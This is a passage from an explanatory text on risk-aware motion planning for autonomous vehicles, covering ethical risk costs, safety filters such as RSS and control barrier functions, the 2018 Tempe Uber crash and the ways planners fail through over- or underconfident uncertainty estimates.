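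In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) replaces the small car with a cyclist. The table below gives invented risks for four ways of driving between the lorry and the cyclist. It omits the lorry driver, who is well protected.

| Plan | Passenger's risk, deaths per billion passes | Cyclist's risk, deaths per billion passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
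| Close to the lorry | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| In the middle | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In the middle, faster | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Close to the cyclist | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Minimising total risk favours driving close to the cyclist, who then bears eight times the passenger's risk. A planner that counts only the passenger's risk would choose the same plan. Minimising the highest individual risk favours the slower pass down the middle.

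A rule favouring equal shares of risk would select the faster pass, although both people would be safer at the lower speed. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Limiting each person's exposure to 3.5 leaves only the slower pass, and a limit of 2 rules out every plan.

### An ethical trajectory planner and its critics

Geisslinger and colleagues built several of these principles into one risk cost. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The risk cost is

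w₁ × (average risk) + w₂ × (average difference in risk) + w₃ × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w₁ × (allowance for responsibility)

The averages cover the road users the car has detected, and γ is a number of at least 1. The allowance reduces the weight of risks that people bring on themselves. If a pedestrian runs into the road against a red light, for example, the planner might count only half of that person's risk, but it never ignores the risk completely. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the allowance will discourage people from deliberately stepping in front of automated cars, but they admit that a program cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

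The planner was tested in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The principles had equal weights, except for responsibility, which was left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. A selfish planner and a standard planner that ignored risk drove the same scenarios. Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the analysis used the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

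The two planners that accounted for risk lowered it for everyone. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, was clearly lower under the ethical one. In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to other road users was similar under both. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The result is good evidence that the cost function changes what the planner counts as risk, but weak evidence that it prevents injuries.

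According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, the published comment *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* objects that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

This can happen with the term for the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off, but in their formula it depends only on how bad a collision could be, not on how likely it is. Suppose a car has two plans that could each lead to a collision with the same pedestrian. Plan A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.1, and plan B has a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. Plan A has 2,000 times the risk, but this term favors it because its possible harm is lower.

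If the planner counts only average risk and greatest harm, weighted equally, it still chooses plan A when γ is 10. Plan B has a cost of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, while plan A has a cost of about 0.0001. When γ is 15, plan B's cost falls to 0.00003 and the planner chooses it. The value of γ therefore determines which of the two ethical principles prevails, and neither principle helps a designer choose that value.

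In the dissertation, which the Technical University of Munich accepted in April 2024, Geisslinger defends the approach as a first engineering proposal that improves on existing planners, but does not claim it is perfect in every case. To set the weights, Geisslinger asked volunteers nine questions, each offering two ways of sharing risk, and averaged the results. The three principles reproduced most participants' answers, which Geisslinger takes as a sign that the principles are a sound basis.

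But the questions came from the same three principles, so the survey was unlikely to reveal a missing one. Geisslinger also acknowledges that the participants were not representative and that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus. The weights exist to settle disagreements between principles, so disagreement is not a defect in itself. It is still unresolved who should choose the weights, and on what grounds.

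### Risk from the other person's point of view

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026), Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the ethical planner for using only the car's own estimate of each risk. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its software may correctly calculate that the gap is sufficient, but the other driver has had no chance to predict the move. Their planner also estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do, and calculates the expected severity of a collision from that person's perspective.

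The study compared an egoistic planner, which counted risk from the car's perspective, an altruistic one, which counted it from the perspective of others, and a collective one, which averaged the two. Each planner also tried to keep to a reference path and speed. The tests covered 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where vehicles merged and 65 from recorded traffic on an American motorway. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left in front of an approaching car, while the other two waited for it to pass.

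Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The average distance the car covered changed by less than 2% in each type of scenario. The altruistic planner did worst overall, since it put the car at much greater risk without consistently lowering other people's risk much further. At T-junctions, the car also covered up to 11% less distance with this planner.

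These percentages describe the planner's own estimates, not crashes. The other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed movements whatever the car did, so their uncertainty about the car could not cause a collision, as it might when real drivers brake or swerve in surprise. Part of the reduction therefore measures how predictable the car seemed rather than how likely it was to hit anybody.

Tolksdorf and colleagues also set other drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand, at a low, moderate or high level, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed others could predict the car well, and slowed to merge behind them when it assumed they could not. A car that overestimated how well others could predict it would therefore drive too boldly.

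### Everyday driving and crash dilemmas

Public discussion of ethics in automated driving has mostly been about dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to kill. These adapt the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from five people to one. Goodall argues that routine risk management matters more. Dilemmas are rare and assume two choices with certain outcomes, whereas a real car has many options with uncertain outcomes. Ordinary driving also distributes small risks among road users, and a slight imbalance in how software does this adds up over many journeys to a difference in the number of people hurt.

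Goodall still finds dilemmas useful for exposing flaws in a principle. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and simply minimises harm, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet, which many people would find unfair.

Risk management needs safeguards too. The official value of a life is for comparing safety measures that prevent deaths among unknown people, and it does not justify killing someone for a benefit worth that amount. Goodall suggests that the value should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. A rule can also discriminate by accident. If a car keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash, it may hit small, cheap cars more often, and their owners may tend to be poorer.

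Krügel's dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) describes the philosopher Davnall's argument that a car facing an unavoidable crash should always brake in a straight line, so the dilemma never arises. This would remove most of the ethical problem from the emergency layer, but not from the planner.

### What people say they want

Early surveys on automated cars used dilemmas. In online studies from 2016, which Krügel summarises, participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers if this saved more pedestrians, but they were much less willing to buy such a car. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected almost 40 million judgements from 233 countries and territories, and the strength of some preferences varied between groups of countries. In both, participants knew for certain who would die.

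Newer surveys cover risk instead. For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) ran a representative survey in Germany, showing people traffic situations on an interactive display and asking how an automated car should drive. The driving people chose differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

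*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. Preferences were very similar across the countries, and in each one the vast majority of people departed from the principle of minimising the probability of an accident. Krügel's dissertation reports that participants in two projects weighed both the probability and the severity of a collision. These results favour planners that account for harm over planners that only limit collision probability.

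Surveys are less useful for setting a risk weight. People who accept some risk in a survey may still prefer to buy a car that protects them, as the 2016 studies suggest. Krügel also lists objections to asking the public at all: preferences may be prejudiced, most participants have little experience of automated cars, and a preference is not an argument. Krügel answers that people who face traffic risks should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable.

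### The same trade-off in a learned planner

In planners trained by reinforcement learning, the rewards used in training set the risk weight. A neural network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose it gains 1 point for each second it saves and loses 1,000 points for a collision. If it learns perfectly, it will accept a collision probability of up to 1 in 1,000 to save a second. By comparison, under the official values, one death is equivalent to about 2.5 billion seconds saved.

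The way a program combines rewards can also unintentionally change how much weight it gives to risk. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) train one network to choose manoeuvres, such as a lane change, and another to steer and accelerate in shorter steps. The first network's reward is the average of the rewards the second collects during the manoeuvre. If nine steps earn 1 point each and the tenth ends in a crash worth −10, the average is only −0.1, so the crash is barely penalised. They therefore drop the average after a collision or similar violation and give the first network the full penalty.

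Jin and colleagues also multiply the risk of each proposed manoeuvre by a weight and check the result against a threshold. They start with a low weight and raise it gradually during training, because a high weight early on could make the network settle into overly cautious driving. If every manoeuvre exceeds the threshold, the program takes the least risky one, much as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does.

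Engineers cannot read the final trade-off between time and collisions from a trained network, as they can from a hand-written cost function. Goodall points out that after a crash, investigators could follow a risk-management program's calculations step by step and adjust the values that led to the decision. With a learned planner, they would have to infer the trade-off from how it drives.

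## Combining a risk-aware planner with an emergency layer

A planner can weigh or limit only the risks in its forecast. If its predictor assumes that pedestrians always use crossings, the planner assigns a collision probability of zero to somebody who crosses elsewhere, and no risk weight will make the car slow down for them. A mattress that falls off a trailer may not fit any of the predictor's categories. An emergency layer can still respond to both, because it only has to detect something solid in the way.

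Planners' own calculations also rely on hard braking. The earlier figures for slowing down beside the van are based on the brakes taking hold half a second after a runner appears. If that delay were 1.5 seconds, the car would need 10.3 metres to stop from 20 km/h instead of 4.7. A change to the emergency layer can therefore make the planner's risk estimates wrong even if the planner is unchanged.

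### Propose, check and fall back

Usually, the planner proposes a trajectory, a separate program checks it against a short list of rules, and a fallback takes over if the check fails. The checker can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to recognise a bad trajectory, not find a good one. Engineers may be able to prove that a dozen formulas are correct, which is far harder to do for a large neural network.

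In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain why they want proof of safety as well as road testing. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in a million hours, and the paper's target is for automated cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculate that showing this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and that the count would restart after every software change. Waymo had driven a little over 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026.

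The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. If the car is about to hit something, it should brake as hard as it can. If a sensor fails on a clear road, a sudden stop would create a new danger, so the car should slow down and pull over. Regulators call the state it is trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Some planners, such as RADIUS, prepare a fallback in advance.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

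Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for such a checker called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. It turns five pieces of common sense into formulas. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or take the right of way by force, it should be careful where it cannot see, and it should avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. The rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

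d = v₁ × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v₁ + ρ × a)² / (2 × b) − v₂² / (2 × B)

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. In the worst case that the formula covers, the car behind speeds up at a rate a for ρ seconds before it responds and then brakes at b, while the car in front brakes at B. If d comes out negative, the required gap is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so the ones here are only examples. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b 6 m/s² and B 8 m/s², with both vehicles travelling at 100 km/h. The four terms are 13.9, 0.25, 69.0 and 48.2 metres, and subtracting the last from the sum of the first three gives a gap of 35 metres. By this rule, the car 5 metres behind a lorry in the earlier example is 30 metres too close.

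When the gap becomes unsafe, the car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof shows that if the car starts with a safe gap, every response to an unsafe gap ends in a safe gap or a standstill without a collision. The proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than B or drives backwards.

The assumptions make a large difference to the required gap.

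| Assumption at 100 km/h | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Example values | 35 m |
| Car in front may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Car behind brakes at only 4 m/s² | 69 m |
| Car in front may stop instantly | 83 m |
| Car behind is on ice and brakes at 1 m/s² | 380 m |

A low value of b gives gentle braking but requires a long gap, which other drivers will keep moving into. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes a version that responds with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A high value of b gives a practical gap, but the responses can be what *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) calls "quite harsh". The ice row shows why *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) rejects a single worst-case distance for all conditions, because people would not want to use a car that left 380 metres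 everywhere. If the car instead adjusts the distance to the road surface, the proof holds only if the car measures the grip correctly.

RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It cannot prevent every collision, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. On the example street, someone still has to decide how fast a hidden pedestrian might reasonably come out from behind the van.

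### Correcting a command

A filter built on a control barrier function corrects an unsafe command instead of rejecting the whole plan. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and the filter lets h fall more and more slowly as it nears zero. In *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the filter chooses the command u that minimises ½ × |u − u₀|², where u₀ is the command it received, without letting h fall faster than α(h), a rate the designer sets. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and must stay at least a metre away, so h is its distance from the wall minus 1 metre, and α(h) is half of h per second. If the commanded speed is 1.5 metres a second, the filter leaves it unchanged while h is above 3 metres and cuts it to 0.5 metres a second when h is 1 metre.

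### Which layer has priority

If the layers' commands differ only in speed, the car can follow the one that brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that this works with several cars at once. Each nearby car puts an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and keeping to the lowest limit satisfies them all.

Steering complicates this because braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can supply 9 m/s² in total, a swerve at 7 m/s² leaves √(9² − 7²), or about 5.7 m/s², for braking, while braking at 9 m/s² leaves nothing for the swerve. An emergency layer that brakes fully whenever something is straight ahead could therefore cancel a swerve that would have worked. To avoid this, the emergency layer has to check the planned trajectory as well as the gap ahead.

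In July 2002, a midair collision above Überlingen, in southern Germany, showed how dangerous an unclear order of priority can be. Air traffic controllers normally keep airliners at cruising height at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If that fails, the backup is TCAS, the collision avoidance system on each aircraft. At Überlingen, a controller told a Russian airliner to descend, and seconds later its TCAS told the crew to climb. The crew kept descending. A cargo plane on a crossing course followed its own TCAS instruction to descend. The planes collided, and all 71 people on board died. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicts the controller.

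The emergency layer can have that priority in the air partly because normal flight looks very different from an emergency. Air traffic controllers' minimum distances are about 60 times the horizontal distance and ten times the vertical distance that count as a near mid-air collision. On a road, a car may properly pass a cyclist with a metre to spare, so a small gap is much weaker evidence that the planner has failed.

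### How late, and how often

The emergency layer should trigger late enough for the planner to act first, but early enough for emergency braking to prevent a collision. To stop behind a stationary car from 30 km/h at 3 m/s², a planner must start braking at a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. An emergency layer that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds can wait until 0.7 seconds, so a threshold of 1 second lets the planner brake first. At 60 km/h, these times are 2.8 and 1.2 seconds, so a 1-second threshold would be too late to prevent a collision.

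Barrier filters involve the same choice. In the example with the wall, the robot starts to slow 3 metres from the edge of the safe region and never brakes harder than 0.75 m/s². If α(h) were four times as large, it would start to slow at 0.75 metres and need to brake at 3 m/s². Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that an established family of filters typically intervenes only at the edge of the safe region. Their own filter has a single setting for how strongly it intervenes.

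If a safety filter intervenes too late, there may be no safe command that the machine can carry out. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where this can happen for simple systems. A filter can also stop a robot before it reaches its goal, according to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), much as a potential field can.

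If the planner works well, the emergency layer should rarely activate. A checker that examines ten trajectories a second examines 36,000 an hour, so wrongly rejecting one in a million would cause a false alarm about every 28 hours. If each false alarm triggers full braking, that is often enough to injure someone. In April 2024, a test car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked needlessly hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, another Zoox car wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and a motorcycle hit that car from behind too. Zoox updated the software and then described both crashes in a recall filing published by NHTSA.

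A genuine activation of the emergency layer means that the planner missed something or that another road user made a serious mistake, so engineers have reason to investigate each one. A low number of activations may mean that the planner is good or that the emergency layer fails to detect danger, so developers have to test the layer with staged or simulated conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes Waymo's tests, in which other road users create the conflict.

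### Sharing sensors and perception

Suppose a planner gets the car into danger once every 10,000 hours, and the emergency layer misses one danger in ten. If the two fail independently, both fail once every 100,000 hours. But if half of the planner's failures come from a perception error that also makes the emergency layer miss the danger, and the layer still misses one in ten of the rest, then it misses 55% of the dangers, or about one every 18,000 hours.

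Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on independence when they estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing for their target of one fatality in a billion hours. They assume that at least two independent subsystems can detect each object. Two subsystems that each fail independently in one hour out of 32,000 would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If the subsystems tend to fail together, the same testing is much weaker evidence that the sensing meets the target.

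With separate equipment, a simpler perception program may raise more false alarms, and the two sets of sensors can interfere with each other. Interference was one reason a test car in Arizona was driving with its factory-fitted emergency braking switched off.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

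The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
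| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The forecast failed for two reasons. Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement, which was evidence that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

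The emergency response then failed because of its design. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second, the software delayed its response for one second. Uber called this action suppression and intended it to prevent needless hard braking after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

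Besides the pause, the software let braking force build up too slowly. The car was about 22 metres away when the pause began. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once, within the software's limits, would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. On the fatality curve used earlier, the risk of death is about 40% at 39 mph and 10% at 23 mph.

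Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. The brake unit also had no way to prioritize one system if both sent braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's stated limit for detecting pedestrians was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, at the same speed as the Uber car, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

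That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she had been streaming a video on a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's system without replacing all its functions had removed a layer of protection.

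When Uber resumed testing that December, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, Uber's radars used a different frequency, and the two companies had agreed on when each system would take priority. Uber had also removed the pause and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software predicted that the woman would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. If the two companies' simulations are right, either a better forecast or Volvo's braking would probably have saved her life. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking without the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about how the system would behave at 45 mph.

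### What the developers of driverless cars describe

Zoox and Waymo both now describe a separate check on the planner. According to Zoox (2026), an extra layer uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. A job notice, Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), adds that this layer runs in parallel with the main software and looks for imminent collisions along the intended path by applying geometric rules and machine learning to raw sensor data. This should protect against mistakes in the main perception software, but less so against a dirty or dazzled sensor, because both programs use the same sensors.

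Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories the main model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this "hard backstop" checks them against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer uses AI, so proving it correct would be harder than proving a set of formulas correct. The main model also produces signals for checking its trajectories. If the layer relied heavily on those signals, it could miss the same objects the model missed.

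Waymo presents the separate layer as an advantage over rivals that use a single neural network to go from sensor data to steering. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the Tempe crash shows what can happen when nothing independent checks the main software.

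Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, describes in *AI Alignment* a planner in which one part proposes many possible behaviours and another ranks them. The company also treats clear traffic rules as conditions that every driver must meet. Neither replaces a fallback for faults, which Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) covers separately, together with redundancy and the minimal risk condition.

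Zoox estimates how many miles its cars will drive per collision, injury and death, and requires the results to be significantly better than human drivers'. It acknowledges that these averages do not adequately cover rare emergencies, so it also requires the car to do at least as well as ordinary human drivers in a set of simulated emergencies. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that this is the company's own method, not an independent certification. Zoox's safety framework and Waymo's two accounts do not include how often the separate emergency layer has intervened or how many of those interventions were needed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of either company's safety record comes from the planner and how much from the emergency layer.

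## How risk-aware planners fail

Most failures of risk-aware planners start with an estimate of uncertainty that is too small or too large. If it is too small, a plan can meet its collision probability limit while the vehicle collides far more often than the limit allows. If it is too large, the planner may reject every path, so the vehicle does not move. If it is larger still, the computed collision probability can start to fall again, and the vehicle drives on as if the path were clear.

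### Too little uncertainty

In the earlier overtaking example, the planner calculated how much gap to leave from its limit on collision probability and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in the cyclist's sideways position. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.8 metres, because the predictor learned from cyclists on smooth paths and this one is dodging potholes.

| Limit in the planner | Gap it leaves | True collision probability | Multiple of the limit |
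|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 m | 21% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1.24 m | 6% | 60 |
| One in a million | 1.90 m | 0.9% | 9,000 |

The tightest limit is off by the largest factor because it depends on the far end of the bell curve, where a modest change in the curve's width changes the probability enormously. Tightening the limit still makes the car safer because it nearly triples the gap, but "one in a million" is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a crash.

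A planner can also become overconfident by choosing among plans, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose ten plans each have a true collision probability of 2%, and the planner estimates each one from 100 random samples. There is a 76% chance that at least one estimate is zero. The planner prefers that plan and estimates its risk as zero, although the real risk is 2%. A fresh set of samples for the chosen plan would usually reveal the error.

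Overconfidence becomes visible when the planner has a collision or near miss in a situation it rated as safe. On real roads, this can take years, so engineers need to compare forecasts with outcomes sooner.

### Scoring a forecast

A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives 1,000 pedestrians each a 10% chance of crossing, about 100 should cross. Engineers cannot check very small probabilities this way, because confirming a one-in-a-million collision probability to within about 10% takes around 100 collisions, and so around 100 million forecasts.

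Position errors are much easier to collect. Engineers can divide each squared error by the variance the predictor claimed for it. In one dimension the average should be 1, and if the real errors are twice as large as claimed, it will be 4. The average shows whether the bell curve is about the right width, but reveals little about its far ends.

Scoring rules grade the probabilities themselves. The Brier score is the average of

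(p − c)²

where p is the predicted probability, and c is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average of

−ln(p) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it did not

The Brier score and log loss are both "proper" scores, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Lower is better for both. For an event with a true probability of 10%, a forecast of 10% has an average Brier score of 0.090 and an average log loss of 0.33. A forecast of 1% has scores of 0.098 and 0.47, and a forecast of 0.01% has scores of 0.100 and 0.92. The Brier score is almost the same for the last two forecasts, but log loss nearly doubles, so log loss is better for detecting a planner that treats real dangers as impossible.

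Both scores also depend on how often the event happens. If collisions occur in 5% of time steps, a forecaster who predicts 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.048 and a log loss of 0.20 without distinguishing dangerous moments from safe ones. A planner's forecasts must score lower than this to show any skill.

### Too much uncertainty

A person walks towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. Both are 0.6 metres wide, so if the robot keeps to the wall, they will pass 1.1 metres apart. With a 5% limit on collision probability, the planner accepts that gap while the standard deviation of the person's sideways position is below 0.67 metres. If the standard deviation grows by 0.3 metres for every second ahead, the planner rejects any plan in which they pass more than 2.2 seconds from now. With a 0.1% limit, the cutoff falls to 1.2 seconds.

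With one person, replanning usually solves the problem, because the forecast covers a shorter time as the robot and the person approach each other. In a crowd, the growing uncertainty ellipses merge and block every route, which *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls "uncertainty explosion". The robot then stops or makes needless detours, which Trautman and Krause called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). It may also swing back and forth indefinitely. *Frozone* (2020) warns that either stopping or swinging back and forth can cause a collision.

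Some planners hold the predicted uncertainty at a small constant value and rely on replanning to correct mistakes. Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that neither this nor better forecasting can solve the problem. Three people walking abreast, evenly spaced across a 3-metre corridor, leave gaps of 0.3 metres. A robot 0.6 metres wide cannot get through, however precisely it predicts where each of them is heading. A person coming the other way would get through because somebody would step aside.

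### Planning for people to make room

Trautman's remedy is to forecast the people and the robot together. The program starts with a separate forecast for each of them, then multiplies the probability of every combined future by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α × exp(−d / (2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α at 1 and h² at 0.5, the factor is 0 when two people would be in the same place, 0.39 at half a metre and 0.86 at 2 metres. This makes futures in which people walk straight into each other unlikely and futures in which each gives way a little likely. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most probable future, then repeats the calculation.

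Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). The robot had to cross 6 metres among people who were not following a script. The first version was easy to overlook, so the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They collected 488 runs over about three months. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was managing to avoid the other, an operator stopped it and counted the run as unsafe.

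| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, if it had faced the first planner's mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Expects people to make room | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Same, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column is recalculated from their counts at each crowd density. The planners that expected cooperation had more of their runs in sparse crowds, so the published comparison overstates the best planner's advantage by showing it as more than three times as safe. After adjusting for crowd density, it was about twice as safe, though some of the counts in dense crowds are very small. The planner with separate forecasts tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was not accurate enough to avoid contact.

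A simple reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it calculated to be safe, had no unsafe runs but could not make progress in crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. The best cooperative planner was nearly as quick as a human driving the robot by remote control at most densities. The researchers first reported that this held up to nearly 1 person per square metre, but *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version, lowers the limit to 0.8.

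A planner that expects people to make room may freeze less often, but it is overconfident if the person it expects to step aside is reading a phone. The cafeteria robot moved slowly and had an operator ready to stop it, but a car that edges into a lane because the next driver will probably brake has much less room for error. *Frozone* therefore tries to reduce freezing without assuming that people will cooperate.

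### Keeping a plan for each possibility

Planners can also freeze because they require a single trajectory that is safe against everything another driver might do. Contingency planning drops this requirement by preparing one short trajectory for the next second or two, followed by a separate continuation for each of the other driver's possible intentions. *RACP* (Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner of this kind for cars.

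The short trajectory has to stay within the risk limit against every intention. Each continuation only has to be safe against its own. The planner picks the combination with the lowest value of

J = J_shared + Σ b(λ) × J(λ)

where J_shared is the cost of the short trajectory, J(λ) is the cost of the continuation for intention λ, and b(λ) is the probability of that intention. The planner updates b(λ) whenever it observes the other car. Say that driving on and turning left start at 50% each. If the car's next position is three times as likely for a driver going straight on, that intention rises to 75%, and a second such observation raises it to 90%.

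The tests covered three simulated scenes: 30 attempts to change lane around another car, 100 runs through a T-junction, and 100 left turns at a crossroads. All the planners had a 5% limit on collision probability multiplied by a severity score.

| Planner | Lane change | T-junction, distance covered | Left turn, distance covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, safe against every intention | Never finished | 83.2 m | 29.2 m | None |
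| One plan, for the likeliest intention | 3.7 s | 96.6 m | 42.3 m | Some in every scene |
| Contingency plan, without updating | 4.5 s | 85.6 m | 37.7 m | None |
| Contingency plan, with updating | 3.8 s | 91.3 m | 40.7 m | None |

The first planner froze. The second was overconfident, and its recorded risk in the lane change reached 10.8%, more than twice the limit. The full contingency planner was nearly as fast as the second, without its collisions. *RACP* reports a "collision rate" of 2.7% to 3.9% for the overconfident planner but doesn't define the term. It cannot be the share of runs with a collision, because even one collision in 30 runs would be 3.3%, which is more than 2.7%.

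The contingency planner gains by postponing the decision to brake. At the T-junction, it came closer to other cars than the planner that allowed for everything (1.6 metres against 2.1) and had higher peak accelerations (2.9 m/s² against 1.2). The gain also depends on how soon the continuations begin, which was after 2.4 seconds in the T-junction tests. When they began after 2 seconds or less, the planner could not find a plan within the limit and fell back on the least risky one it had.

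The simulator gave each driver at the T-junction an intention from the same list that the planner used, so the tests show how well the planner chooses among known possibilities but not how it handles a driver who does something that is not on the list. The planner also took 175 milliseconds per cycle on average, too slow for ten cycles a second, although it was written in Python and many of its checks could run in parallel.

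### Probability dilution

Suppose an obstacle is 3 metres to one side of the planned path, as best the sensors can tell, and a collision happens if its true position is within 1 metre of the path. With a bell curve for the error, the collision probability is

P = Φ(−2 / σ) − Φ(−4 / σ)

| Standard deviation σ | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 16% |
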